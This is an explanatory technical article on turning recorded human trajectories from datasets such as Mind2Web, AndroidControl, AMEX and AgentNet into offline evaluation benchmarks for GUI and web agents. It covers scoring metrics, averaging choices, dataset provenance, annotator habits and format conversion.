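# Building evaluation benchmarks for GUI and web agents from recorded human trajectories

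## Recorded trajectories and how agents are scored against them

A GUI agent is a program that operates other software through its graphical user interface, which consists of the buttons, menus and text fields that people use. Given an instruction such as "find one-way flights from New York to Toronto", the agent repeatedly observes the screen and clicks or types something until it stops. Web agents work in a browser, while other GUI agents work on phones or whole desktops. Most current agents use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, which in this case specifies an action such as a click at a given pixel.

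One popular way to measure how often an agent does the right thing starts from recordings of people. Someone carries out a task while a tool logs every screen and every action. The builder of a benchmark (a fixed test with fixed scoring) then shows an agent one of those screens, withholds what the person did next, and checks whether the agent picks the same action. The scoring code is often simple, but the builder has to make many decisions to get from the raw log to a published score, such as which recordings to keep and what counts as "the same action". Each of these decisions can change what the score measures.

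### What a recording contains

A trajectory is the recording of one task, made up of an instruction and an ordered series of steps. Each step pairs an observation (whatever the tool stored of the screen) with the action the person took, which becomes the recorded answer.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format and metrics that web-agent papers still use. Its dataset contains 2,350 tasks, which crowd workers performed on 137 real websites. Each action pairs a target element with an operation. The element is a node in the DOM, the tree of elements that makes up a web page. The operation is Click, Type or Select Option, and Type and Select Option also include the text to type or the option to choose. Hovering and pressing Enter count as clicks. There is no scroll or "finished" action, so a Mind2Web score doesn't measure whether an agent can tell when to stop. For the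 observations, the dataset includes a self-contained copy of each page's HTML and a snapshot of the DOM with its layout, along with the network traffic and a full trace of the session.

Phone recordings differ slightly. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older users, stores a screenshot, an XML file of the interface's element hierarchy, and the action. However, a tap is only a pair of coordinates, which do not show how large the button was. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HyperTrack, a phone dataset in which annotators marked a bounding box, the rectangle an element occupies, around the target of every click.

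To see how a trajectory becomes a test, suppose the person in the flight example clicked "One way", typed New York into the first field, typed Toronto into the second, and clicked "Search". Those four steps give four test items. The third consists of the instruction, the two earlier actions written out as text, and the page as it looked with New York filled in. Its recorded answer is the destination field plus the operation "type Toronto". Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, write an agent as a policy

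$$\pi(a_t \mid \ell, h_t, o_t),$$

the probability that it takes action $a_t$ given the instruction $\ell$, the history $h_t$ of earlier observations and actions, and the current observation $o_t$. In a test built from a recording, all three inputs come out of the log.

One recording therefore yields many scored questions. Multimodal-Mind2Web, a later version of the dataset with a screenshot before every action, has a "cross-task" test split: new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data. In the copy that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, used, 177 tasks supply 1,339 steps. (The original text-only split has 252 tasks, so scores on the two are not scores on the same test.)

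The builder also chooses what the agent sees. Deng and colleagues counted 1,135 elements on an average page, too many to feed to the language models of the time at reasonable cost. They cut that to 580 by removing invisible and meaningless elements, then trained a small language model to rank the rest. A larger model chose among the top 50. On the cross-task split, those 50 included the right element in 88.9% of cases, so the larger model could not choose correctly on about one step in nine.

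### Offline and online evaluation

In offline evaluation, an agent answers questions based on recorded trajectories, but its answers are not executed. In online evaluation, the agent acts in a working application, and a script, a model or a person judges the result.

Online evaluation is the obvious way to learn whether an agent finishes tasks, but it takes a lot of work. In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a test on WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of websites, needed freshly reset sites for every run, a cap of 25 steps per task, and a language model to judge answers that a script could not match exactly. When Fan and colleagues ran phone agents in Android emulators (software copies of a phone), some episodes failed before the agent had done anything, because the task's setup failed or the emulator stopped responding, and each had to be rerun in a fresh emulator. Many everyday apps do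 not run in emulators at all, so testers have to use physical phones. *PersonalAlign* (2026) notes that somebody then has to inspect every run by hand, and that the outcome can depend on the app version and the handset. Cost also limits which models are tested online. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several models for locating screen elements in offline tests, but used only their own in the online tests.

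Recordings avoid nearly all of this. The test is a set of files, so it needs no running environment, accounts or resets, and two laboratories can test their agents on the same screens a year apart. It can still cover real commercial websites, which nobody outside the company could host or reset. It also scores the agent at every step, whereas an online run gives one score per task. *OpenCUA* (2025) calls that online signal sparse and high-variance, and cites this as a reason for building an offline benchmark of 100 desktop tasks from recordings.

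The recorded files cover only the path the person took. If the agent picks a different action, no stored page shows what would have happened, and the benchmark normally marks the action wrong, even if it would also have led to the goal.

### The Mind2Web metrics

Deng and colleagues defined four measures. Write $M$ for the number of tasks and $n_i$ for the number of steps in task $i$.

Element accuracy asks whether the agent chose an acceptable element. At step $t$ of task $i$, with $\hat e_{it}$ the agent's choice and $P_{it}$ the set of accepted elements,

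$$e_{it} = \mathbf{1}[\hat e_{it} \in P_{it}],$$

which is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. $P_{it}$ is a set because a button often contains a separate piece of text, and clicking either does the same thing. Deng and colleagues take the nearest clickable element at or above the one the worker selected and accept it together with the visible elements inside its box.

Operation F1 compares words, or more exactly tokens. Let $T_r$ be the tokens of the recorded operation and its value, and $T_p$ those of the agent's. Precision is the share of $T_p$ that also occurs in $T_r$, recall is the share of $T_r$ that also occurs in $T_p$, and F1 is their harmonic mean. *SkillLens* (2026) writes it in the equivalent form

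$$F_{it} = \frac{2\,|T_p \cap T_r|}{|T_p| + |T_r|}.$$

If the recorded answer is "type New York" and the agent answers "type New York City", the two share three tokens and F1 is 6/7, about 0.86. For a click, only the operation's name is compared, so F1 is either 0 or 1.

A step succeeds only if the element is acceptable and the operation matches completely. A task succeeds only if all its steps do:

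$$s_{it} = e_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[F_{it} = 1], \qquad \text{task success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{n_i} s_{it}.$$

"New York City" scores 0.86 on one measure and 0 on the other two, though a flight site might well treat the two entries the same way.

There remains the question of how to average the steps. Deng and colleagues used a macro average: first over the steps within each task, then over tasks,

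$$\text{step success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} s_{it}.$$

The alternative, a micro average, pools the steps from all tasks and averages over them. If an agent gets both steps right in a 2-step task and 4 steps right in a 10-step task, its macro average is (100% + 40%)/2 = 70% and its micro average is 6/12 = 50%. Agents that do worse on long tasks tend to score higher under the macro average. Current papers differ in which average they use. Fan and colleagues keep the 2023 rule for Multimodal-Mind2Web, while *SkillLens* pools the steps. *SKILL.nb* (2026), which describes a system that stores and reuses web workflows, reports macro averages for element accuracy and F1 and a micro average for step success.

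On phone datasets, "step success" may be looser still. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) requires a click on the AndroidControl dataset to land inside the target's bounding box and typed text to match. Fan and colleagues, following an earlier project's scoring rules on the same dataset, accept a point within 14% of the screen from the recorded one and text with a token F1 of 0.5. They also ignore the action's name and leave out steps that have neither a target nor an argument, such as going back or stopping. Both papers call the result a step success rate.

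### Scoring with the human's history supplied

For all these step scores, the benchmark tests each step separately and gives the agent the history of the human's actions, regardless of the agent's earlier answers.

Suppose the agent in the flight example types Toronto into the departure field. On a live site it would now have a form with the wrong city in it, and would have to notice and repair that. Offline it loses one step. The next item shows the page with New York safely in place and a history in which nothing went wrong. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, put the contrast in symbols. In a shorter notation, with $k$ running over the steps before $t$, it reads

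$$h_t^{\text{offline}} = (o_k, a_k)_{k<t}, \qquad h_t^{\text{live}} = (\hat o_k, \hat a_k, \hat c_k)_{k<t}.$$

Plain letters stand for the human's screens and actions, hats mark those of the agent's own run, and $\hat c_k$ is the reasoning text the agent wrote at step $k$. An offline agent gets only the left-hand history, so it never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

Supplying the human's actions to the agent affects the step success rate more than the task success rate. A task counts as a success only if every action matches, in which case the agent's actions are the same as the human's and supplying them gives the agent no extra help. The step success rate also counts steps after the agent's first error, many of which the agent might never have reached by itself.

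Lu and colleagues tried a compromise on AndroidControl's recordings. They kept the agent's own outputs in the history and ended the task at the first mismatch with the human's action. Across the models they compared, this score tracked success in AndroidWorld, an online benchmark of 116 phone tasks, much more closely than the ordinary offline step score did ($R^2$ = 0.934 versus 0.470). Qu and colleagues tested a milder variant that substitutes the human's action after a mismatch and continues. It also tracked AndroidWorld better than the ordinary score, though they compared only six models. Both methods still show the agent only screens from the human's recording, so neither tests whether it can recover from its mistakes.

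### From steps to whole tasks

Flan-T5-XL, an open language model, had the highest step success of the models that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned. On the cross-task split, it got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of tasks (13 of 252) right.

How surprising is that drop? The average Mind2Web task has 7.3 actions. If every step were an independent draw with a 52% chance of success, a task of average length would come out entirely right with probability

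$$0.52^{7.3} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8%, about two tasks in 252. The real figure is six times higher. (To reach 5.2% with independent steps, a model would need to get 67% of them right.)

Part of the excess comes from variation in task length, because short tasks raise the average success rate more than long ones lower it. If each step succeeds independently 52% of the time, 7-step tasks succeed 1.0% of the time. If half the tasks instead have 4 steps and half have 10, the average rises to 3.7%, though the mean length is still 7. The rest presumably comes from errors that cluster within tasks. Whether a model can use a site's date picker, for example, may affect several steps of the same task. If step success were 72% on half of the 7-step tasks and 32% on the other half, the overall step rate would still be 52%, but 5.0% of tasks would succeed. Deng and colleagues did not publish the breakdown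 needed to separate the two effects.

Later cross-task results show the same pattern. The *Mind2Web* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of evaluations, reports a re-run of GPT-4 with the original multiple-choice format, and *SKILL.nb* gives figures from 2026.

| System, cross-task split | Steps right | Tasks right | Tasks right if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, Deng and colleagues | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
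| Flan-T5-L, Deng and colleagues | 50.3% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 on 50 tasks, Deng and colleagues | 36.2% | 2.0% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4, Inspect Evals | 41.7% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| *SKILL.nb* | 45.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

The smaller Flan-T5 got fewer steps right than the larger one but more tasks right, so the two measures can rank models differently. However, the gap is only five tasks, and GPT-4's 2.0% in the 2023 paper is a single task.

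These numbers are out of date as measures of what agents can do. On a corrected version of Multimodal-Mind2Web, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5, with a separate model to locate elements, got 47.0% of steps right, and their own 8-billion-parameter model got 50.5%. These scores are similar to those from 2023, but the older models picked from a filtered list of elements, while the newer ones have to find the spot on a screenshot. A model that matches the human on fewer than half of single steps can also complete more than half of live tasks. *HyWe* (2026) lists GPT-5 as completing 57.7% of whole tasks on Online-Mind2Web, which runs on real websites, and GPT-5.5 as completing 74.7%.

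The tasks and the surrounding software differ between those two tests, so the comparison is loose. *UItron* (2025) makes a closer comparison, using comparable offline and online tasks on Chinese phone apps, and there too the same models scored higher online. It attributes this to live agents being able to recover from errors, while offline a single failed step fails the whole task. The 5.2% from 2023 therefore measured how often a model reproduced a person's entire path, which is harder than completing the task.

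### The order of construction

Builders who turn existing recordings into a benchmark follow roughly the same steps. They choose source datasets and convert them to one format, because datasets name the same action differently, such as "tap" or "click", and may use different coordinate scales. Next they remove trajectories that are incomplete, failed or corrupt, or that do not match their own instructions. They rebuild missing or faulty screenshots and page states if they can. Then they check the recorded answers for errors, because an annotator's mistake penalizes every agent that acts correctly. Many builders also add annotations that the original recordings lacked, such as clearer instructions or a description of each screen. Finally, they score agents, which requires deciding which actions to accept besides the human's own.

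## Where the recordings come from

A benchmark builder first has to choose which recordings to start from. The recording method matters more later on than the size of the dataset, though size is easiest to compare, because the builder can only make repairs using what the recording tool stored. For example, a builder who has the page's code can still work out a button's edges, but one who has only a screenshot and a pair of coordinates has to guess.

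### What the tools stored

Mind2Web collected its demonstrations through a custom tool rather than from ordinary browsing. Deng and colleagues built the tool on Playwright, a library that lets a program control a browser. It showed the browser in one window and a text menu in another. Each worker first practised the task without being recorded, closing pop-ups and clearing CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) along the way. The worker then returned to the homepage, reset anything that had changed, and began the real demonstration. At every step the worker clicked an element, and the tool highlighted it but blocked the click. The tool acted on the page only after the worker chose an operation from the menu.

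Under this protocol, nobody has to infer from coordinates which element the worker meant. However, the menu also offered a fake click, which the tool recorded like any other click but did not execute, so that workers would not post real comments or book real appointments. The recording doesn't show what a fake click would have done, so nobody can later add a test question about the result.

For *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), raters operated an emulated phone with a mouse and keyboard. The recording tool captured the session ten times a second and reduced each gesture to the points where the virtual finger touched the screen and where it lifted. If the two points were nearly the same, the gesture counted as a tap. Raters could not use the on-screen keyboard and typed text into a separate field instead, so entering a word is recorded as one action rather than a series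 of taps.

Rawles and colleagues chose not to store a tree of screen elements because many apps supply a poor one or none. Instead, they ran text recognition and an icon detector over the screenshots, and they call the output noisy. In a third of the standard test episodes, at least one tap lands outside every detected element. The 14% tolerance that Fan and colleagues applied to AndroidControl comes from this dataset, where the exact target is often unknown.

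AndroidControl, introduced in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), includes an accessibility tree with every screenshot. Annotators operated real Pixel phones through a web page on a desktop computer, which offered eight actions and showed a new screenshot after each one. Before acting, they typed what they were about to do, such as "set the hours to 6". The dataset has a goal for each task and an instruction for each step, both in the annotator's own words, with the typing errors left in. When an instruction covers several actions, the dataset repeats it for each of them. If a benchmark builder turns every pair of instruction and screen into a test item, some items will show a screen where the annotator has already done part of what the instruction asks.

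*GUI Odyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) recorded people doing tasks that span several apps on emulated phones and tablets, with a screenshot saved before each action. For the version released a year later, *GUIOdyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4o wrote the step instructions. According to its supplement, the model was given the overall goal, the screenshot and the recorded action, with a box marking where the person had clicked. Each instruction describes whatever the person did, so if the person tapped the wrong button, the instruction will probably be to tap that button too. The dataset's target boxes also come from a model, SAM2, which outlines objects in images, so they are estimates of where the button ends, whereas AndroidControl's boxes come from the operating system.

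The operating system's boxes also have faults. In *AMEX*, Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024) saved an XML layout file with each Android screenshot and found that the files listed elements hidden underneath the active layer, such as buttons behind an open menu. People spent about 3,000 hours removing these boxes by hand. Recording the dataset's roughly 3,000 tasks took about 300 hours, or six minutes each.

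On desktops, the newer tools record video. Annotators recorded AgentNet, the dataset behind *OpenCUA*, with a program that ran in the background on their own computers and captured the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and accessibility trees. A typical task produces thousands of these signals, so a set of rules merges key presses into text and scrolls into single movements, and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. CUA-Suite (2026) also provides continuous video, at 30 frames per second.

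If a screenshot shows the wrong moment, a benchmark builder who has the video can look for a better frame. AgentNet takes its frames from just before each action. Mind2Web offers another way to recover the right moment, since it saved the network traffic so that others could replay parts of a session. GUI-Odyssey keeps only one screenshot per step, so a bad one can't be replaced.

### Sizes and contents compared

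| Dataset | Platform | Size | Who proposed the tasks | Stored for each step | Missing | Wrong steps | Licence stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Web | 2,350 tasks, 7.3 steps on average | Crowd workers, after seeing ChatGPT examples | Page copy, DOM snapshot, target element, operation (plus network traffic and trace) | Scrolling, pop-ups, stop action | Removed | CC BY 4.0 |
| Android in the Wild | Emulated Android phones | 715,142 tasks, 6.5 steps | Researchers, phone help pages, a language model | Screenshot, detected text and icons, gesture points | Element tree | Discouraged, partly checked | – |
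| AndroidControl | Physical Android phones | 15,283 tasks, 5.5 steps | Annotators, from generated descriptions of app features | Screenshot, accessibility tree, action, typed instruction | Stop action | Discouraged | – |
| GUI-Odyssey (2025) | Emulated Android phones and tablet | 8,334 tasks, 15.3 steps | Researchers and GPT-4, using templates | Screenshot, action, estimated target box, generated instruction and descriptions | Element tree | Discouraged, then filtered | CC BY 4.0 |
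| AMEX | Emulated Android phones | 3,046 tasks, 12.8 steps | Annotators and GPT | Screenshot, XML layout, action | Step instructions | Kept | – |
| AgentNet | Windows, macOS, Ubuntu | 22,625 tasks, 18.6 steps | Annotators, from a list of about 200 apps and websites | Video frame, accessibility tree, action | Part of the Ubuntu recordings, which is unreleased | Kept | – |

OpenGVLab's Hugging Face page for *GUI-Odyssey* lists the dataset's licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone modify and republish the data with credit. A builder of a merged benchmark needs to do both. The papers on Android in the Wild and AMEX don't name a licence for the data, so a builder has to find out the licence terms before redistributing their screenshots.

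WebLINX and GUIAct, two other human-recorded web datasets, often appear beside these. Li and colleagues list WebLINX with 2,337 demonstrations on 155 websites. Its users give instructions over several turns of dialogue, whereas Mind2Web users state the whole task at the start. WebLINX tasks are also far longer than Mind2Web's, averaging 43 steps. *OpenCUA* lists GUIAct with 2,482 web tasks averaging 6.7 steps.

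Published counts like these need checking against the files. *OpenCUA*'s comparison lists 2,346 tasks for Android in the Wild, not 715,142, and 2,991 for AMEX, not 3,046. It also lists Android in the Wild as having an element tree, which Rawles and colleagues say it lacks, and AMEX as having none, though Chai and colleagues saved one for each screen. Some of these differences presumably come from subsets or later releases that left files out.

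A large dataset can also cover a narrow range of tasks. In Android in the Wild, 625,542 episodes (87% of the total) show Google's own apps, and they cover just 306 instructions. That is about 2,000 recordings per instruction, so a builder who samples episodes at random will mostly draw from those 306 instructions. The repetition is useful for seeing how differently people carry out the same instruction.

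After recording whole tasks, raters went back through the recordings, picked out stretches of two to five frames, and named what happened in each, such as "add item to cart". This added 26,303 short tasks to the dataset. Their screens also appear in the longer recordings under other instructions, so the same screen can end up in both the training and test sets when the data is divided.

Task length affects how much each source counts in a merged benchmark. AndroidControl has nearly twice as many tasks as GUI-Odyssey, but its tasks are shorter, so it has only about 84,000 steps compared with GUI-Odyssey's 128,000. GUI-Odyssey therefore has more influence on a micro average, which weights every step equally, while AndroidControl has more influence on a macro average, which weights every task equally.

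### Who thought up the tasks

All of these datasets consist of commissioned demonstrations rather than recordings of what people would have done anyway. This is true even of AgentNet, whose annotators worked on their own machines. The datasets differ in how much freedom the people being recorded had.

For Android in the Wild, the data-collection tool assigned raters instructions at random and started each episode from a random screen. GUI-Odyssey's annotators worked from templates such as "Listen to {item} for beginners and create a to-do list", with the item filled in from a set of candidates. For AMEX, people wrote five to ten tasks per app, and GPT expanded each set to between 80 and 100. People then removed the unworkable tasks, such as a search for electronics in the app of Sephora, a beauty retailer.

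Mind2Web's workers invented their own tasks after seeing ten samples from a set of 50 that ChatGPT had produced for each website. Deng and colleagues told workers not to copy the samples and rejected proposals that were too similar. Li and colleagues used a language model to describe generic app features ("in a note taking app you can create a new note with details") and let annotators turn each description into a task in any app they liked. This brought in less popular and regional apps, which matter because well-known apps tend to have better accessibility trees and are easier for an agent to read.

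These rules determine which tasks an average score covers. Mind2Web stopped offering a website to annotators once it had about 20 tasks, so its sites have roughly equal weight regardless of how many people use them. AgentNet's annotators had to aim for more than 15 steps, and reviewers rejected anything under five. Its average of 18.6 steps therefore reflects these rules and is a poor guide to how long desktop tasks usually are. An agent's success rate on either dataset doesn't estimate how often it would succeed at what a typical user asks.

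Assigned tasks cause another problem when the annotator knows something that the instruction leaves out. In the 2024 version of GUI-Odyssey, Lu, Shao and colleagues told annotators which apps to use but kept the app names out of the instructions, reasoning that people usually don't name them. An agent that reads the podcast instruction might reasonably open Spotify. If the annotator was told to use Google Podcasts, the recorded answer is to tap a different icon, and the agent's step is marked wrong because the instruction didn't name the app. The examples published with the 2025 version do name the apps. Li and colleagues avoided the problem from the start by asking annotators to name the app unless it was obvious.

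Some assigned tasks are impossible. Rawles and colleagues gave raters a button to press in these cases, such as when the instruction was to turn on a flashlight that an emulated phone doesn't have. The button press is recorded as the correct answer, and an agent trained only on successful recordings has no examples of this action. The screenshot also may not show why a task is impossible. For example, "Show my starred emails" counted as impossible when the internet was down.

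### Clean paths and wrong turns

Most of these protocols were designed to record a direct route through the task, without detours. Rawles and colleagues told raters to avoid unrelated clicks and unnecessary scrolling, and the instructions for AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey were similar. Mind2Web went furthest, since annotators practised each task before recording it and superfluous steps were removed afterwards. The resulting recordings look like the work of someone who already knows how to do the task, so an agent tested on them rarely sees a page opened by mistake and seldom has to close an advertisement. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that pop-ups are a significant part of the real web and leave them to future work.

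The AMEX and AgentNet datasets deliberately include recordings in which people make mistakes. Chai and colleagues, who built AMEX, had noticed that agents trained on existing datasets were bad at returning to an earlier page, because those datasets contained so few examples of anyone pressing the back button. *OpenCUA*, which introduced AgentNet, similarly argues that flawless demonstrations limit a model's ability to notice and correct errors. Its training process has a language model compare the screenshots before and after each action, and ignores any step that the model judges wrong or redundant.

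Mistakes in a recording can be useful for training but bad for a test. Suppose someone looking for a flight opens the "Hotels" page by mistake, goes back, and then opens "Flights". If every recorded action is scored as correct, the first step rewards an agent for opening "Hotels" and penalizes one that goes straight to "Flights". The second step is a good test item, because it checks whether an agent goes back when it is on the wrong page and has a mistake in its history. A recording without mistakes can't provide such an item. A builder working with AMEX or AgentNet should therefore leave the mistaken click in the history that the agent sees, but not score it. This tests recovery from someone else's mistake, which may be easier or harder for an agent than recovery from its own.

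Cases where the annotator gives up are harder to classify. In one example from the supplement to *GUIOdyssey*, the task calls for a New York travel itinerary using the social app Threads and the hotel site Booking.com. The annotator searched Threads once for "New York City, USA itinerary", got no results, and marked the task impossible. Many people would have tried a shorter query, and an agent that did so would be marked wrong on that step.

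Even when annotators record how a task ended, that information may not reach the benchmark builder. Li and colleagues had annotators tag every AndroidControl recording as successful, infeasible or failed, but the published list of fields in the data files includes only the goal, screenshots, trees, actions and step instructions. AndroidControl also has no stop action. Li and colleagues added one to the end of every episode for their own experiments, so a test of whether an agent stops at the right time would depend on a step that no annotator took.

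### The people and their habits

Mind2Web recruited its workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers needed at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%, and then had to pass a qualification test. Deng and colleagues point out that this screening may favour people who are unusually good at using the web. They also chose websites by popularity in the United States, and nearly all are in English. An agent that scores well on Mind2Web can follow the routes of practised users on American sites, but it may not do as well on, say, a Brazilian tax portal.

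The instructions in Android in the Wild are all in English. The raters are contractors, and Rawles and colleagues disclose little about them, citing privacy rules. They also warn that using a mouse may have changed how raters behaved, since people swipe and tap differently with a thumb.

Other datasets depend on very few people. Twenty annotators produced all of AndroidControl over a year, an average of more than 760 recordings each. For the last four months of that year, Li and colleagues asked them to impersonate 20 invented characters with jobs, hobbies and weekend plans. This probably added more variety to the tasks than to the way the annotators moved through an app. GUI-Odyssey's first version came from its own co-authors, who practised on ten episodes before starting.

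An experiment by Chai and colleagues gives some indication of how much such habits matter. They trained the same model separately on AMEX and on Android in the Wild, which use the same set of action types, and tested each version on both datasets.

| Training data | Correct actions on Android in the Wild | Correct actions on AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 76.3% | 45.6% |
| AMEX | 56.2% | 69.3% |

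Agents tested on Android in the Wild or AMEX scored lower when they were trained on the other dataset, by 20 points on one test and 24 on the other. Chai and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotators' habits. To open an app, Android in the Wild's raters tended to search for it by name, while AMEX's annotators preferred to look through the app library. Both methods work on a phone, but only one matches the recorded answer. AMEX's apps are also newer and look different, and the two training sets differ greatly in size, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the lost points are due to habit.

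If a benchmark merges several datasets, an agent trained on one of them will have an advantage on that part of the benchmark over an equally capable agent trained on other data, because it will have learned the preferences of that dataset's annotators. Reporting a separate score for each dataset at least makes the advantage visible.

### Recordings made by agents

Recording people is slow, and datasets increasingly contain runs by software. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a shift from manual annotation to a mixture of sources, and cites several systems that produce the newer data. AUTO-Explorer has an agent explore apps and collect screenshots, FaraGen generates web trajectories in bulk, and EvoCUA pairs each generated task with a program that checks whether the agent completed it. The usual comparison tables list agent-made datasets alongside human ones. AgentTrek, which is agent-made,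 has 10,398 web tasks by *OpenCUA*'s count, more than four times as many as Mind2Web. ScaleCUA (2025) contains both kinds of data, so a benchmark builder who wants only the human-curated part has to separate it first.

Software agents carried out the tasks in GUI-360 on Windows, so its recorded answers are a model's actions. Step success on such data measures how often the tested agent agrees with the agent that made the recording. An agent built on the same underlying model may score higher because it tends to choose the same actions. Keeping only successful runs would add another bias, because the test would leave out every task that the recording agent could not do, which is where a better agent would stand out.

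Generated runs are cheap and expose nobody's personal files. Where a checking program exists, each run also comes with evidence that the task was completed. Few human recordings include such evidence, because the person usually just declares the task finished. The evidence is only as reliable as the checker, and *HyMobileAgent* lists checker reliability as an open problem.

Datasets of human recordings also contain machine-made material. An automatic script collected part of AMEX's 104,876 screenshots by tapping and scrolling through apps. AMEX's 3,046 human tasks average 12.8 steps, which accounts for only about 39,000 screens, so the script probably supplied most of the rest. The script's screens can be used for grounding questions such as "where is the search button?", but not in trajectories, because nobody was pursuing a goal. A single trajectory may also combine a person's clicks with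 an instruction from GPT-4 and target boxes from SAM2, so a benchmark builder has to record the origin of each part separately.

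## Converting different datasets to one format

A benchmark built from several datasets needs one program that can load and score them all. Converting their different file layouts takes time but has little effect on scores. The datasets also differ in what they call each action and in how much of a person's activity counts as one action. These differences affect scores because every recorded answer is an action.

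### A merged dataset and its benchmark

*Universal Retrieval for Multimodal Trajectory Modeling* (2025) describes a whole conversion, from raw recordings to a retrieval benchmark called GAE-Bench. A model gets a task description, usually with part of a recording, and has to find the matching screen or recording in a large collection. An agent could use such a model to look up how somebody did a similar task.

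The recordings come from five web sources: Mind2Web, WebLINX, GUIAct, AutoWebGLM (a project that built a web agent), and human runs on WebArena's self-hosted sites.

| Source | Tasks | Screens | Screens per task | Action types in its list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 1,468 | 9,621 | 6.6 | 3 |
| AutoWebGLM | 140 | 620 | 4.4 | 10 |
| WebArena | 201 | 1,221 | 6.1 | 4 |
| WebLINX | 485 | 6,882 | 14.2 | 9 |
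| GUIAct | 5,453 | 64,449 | 11.8 | 9 |
| Total | 7,747 | 82,793 | 10.7 | |

GUIAct supplies 70% of the tasks and 78% of the screens in the merged set. The set includes only 62% of Mind2Web's 2,350 tasks and 21% of WebLINX's 2,337 demonstrations. The builders removed invalid trajectories and corrupted screens by hand, but they don't report their rules or how many they removed. We therefore can't tell whether the missing tasks were broken or were never considered.

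Every observation in the merged set is a screenshot at its original resolution. Every action has an operation, a target and a value. The target is a bounding box whose coordinates are fractions of the screenshot's width and height. For example, typing "Elon Musk" into a field becomes the operation "type", the value "Elon Musk", and a box that starts 57% of the way across the screenshot and 21% of the way down.

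The merged dataset keeps each source's own names for operations. For example, entering text is still "type" in recordings from Mind2Web, "textInput" in those from WebLINX, "input" in those from GUIAct and "type_string" in those from AutoWebGLM. Before a model reads a recording, it gets the source's list of actions with a short explanation of each. This makes it easy to add another source, because nobody has to fit its actions into an existing list. However, measuring how well a model handles typing across the whole dataset still requires translating the names.

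WebLINX demonstrations are dialogues, but the dataset's action list has no action for speaking to the user. Leaving out the dialogue turns at an earlier stage may partly explain why the average length fell from 43 steps to 14 screens. WebArena's action list has click, key press, option selection and checkbox, but no action for typing text, so typed words presumably appear as key presses.

AutoWebGLM has no screenshots, only simplified HTML. The builders used the language model GPT-4o-mini to expand this HTML into complete pages, which they rendered in a browser. They prompted the model to preserve all the information and the identifier of the relevant element, and to add styling to make the page "visually appealing". The screenshots therefore show pages that nobody used, and the model's layout determines where the buttons appear. The builders also used GPT-4o-mini to write a one-sentence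 description of every screen in the merged set.

The builders then cut the recordings into test questions. In their notation, a trajectory with $n$ steps alternates between screens and actions:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n, a_n).$$

Here $s_i$ is the screen at step $i$ and $a_i$ is what the person did on it. Each point between two steps gives eight questions. Four of them supply what came before the cut (either the whole first part or just its last screen) and ask for what came after it (either the whole remainder or just the next screen). The other four go backwards in time. Each recording also gives seven questions that start from text alone. One asks for the recording that matches its own instruction, one asks for its final screen, and five use altered instructions. To make these, GPT-4o-mini replaced the names in the original instruction and reworded the result, so "Buy a t-shirt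 for children on Amazon" might become "Order a laser printer on eBay". The T-shirt recording is still the correct answer, because it shows the same kind of task. Finally, 60,031 questions ask for the screen that fits a generated description. The total is

$$8\,(82{,}793 - 7{,}747) + 7 \times 7{,}747 + 60{,}031 = 714{,}628.$$

Under this definition of a trajectory, the final screen $s_n$ is the one before the last action. In the flight example from Mind2Web-style data, it shows the completed search form rather than the list of flights. AutoWebGLM has a separate "finish" action, so the final screen of a recording that ends with it shows the completed task. The instruction "find the last screen" therefore means different things depending on the source.

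Long recordings don't fit into current models' input, so the builders trained and tested on a smaller version. For questions about whole recordings, this version includes only recordings with fewer than ten steps, which leaves 86% of Mind2Web's recordings but 52% of GUIAct's and 43% of WebLINX's. The builders set aside a random sample of recordings as an "out-of-domain" test with 27,139 questions. They divided the remaining questions into 514,956 for training and 21,805 for an "in-domain" test. The out-of-domain recordings don't appear in the training data, but their websites may. The in-domain questions can come from the same recordings as the training questions.

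Their model, GAE-Retriever, turns each question $k$ and each candidate answer $v$ into a vector, $f(k)$ and $f(v)$, and picks the candidate with the largest dot product. They trained it from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, by minimizing

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f(k)^\top f(v^+)/T\right)}{\sum_{v \in B}\exp\left(f(k)^\top f(v)/T\right)},$$

where $v^+$ is the right answer, $B$ is the set of candidates in the current training batch and $T$ is a constant. The loss falls as the right answer's score rises relative to the others. In the table below, Recall@1 is the share of questions for which the model ranks the right answer first, and Recall@5 the share for which it ranks it in the top five. VLM2Vec-V2.2 was the strongest existing model tested, and it had no training on this data.

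| Source | Recall@1, VLM2Vec-V2.2 | Recall@1, GAE-Retriever | Recall@5, VLM2Vec-V2.2 | Recall@5, GAE-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 10.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 50.7% |
| AutoWebGLM | 15.7% | 22.1% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| WebArena | 9.1% | 10.3% | 29.1% | 31.7% |
| WebLINX | 10.7% | 13.7% | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| GUIAct | 12.2% | 25.7% | 33.1% | 59.2% |

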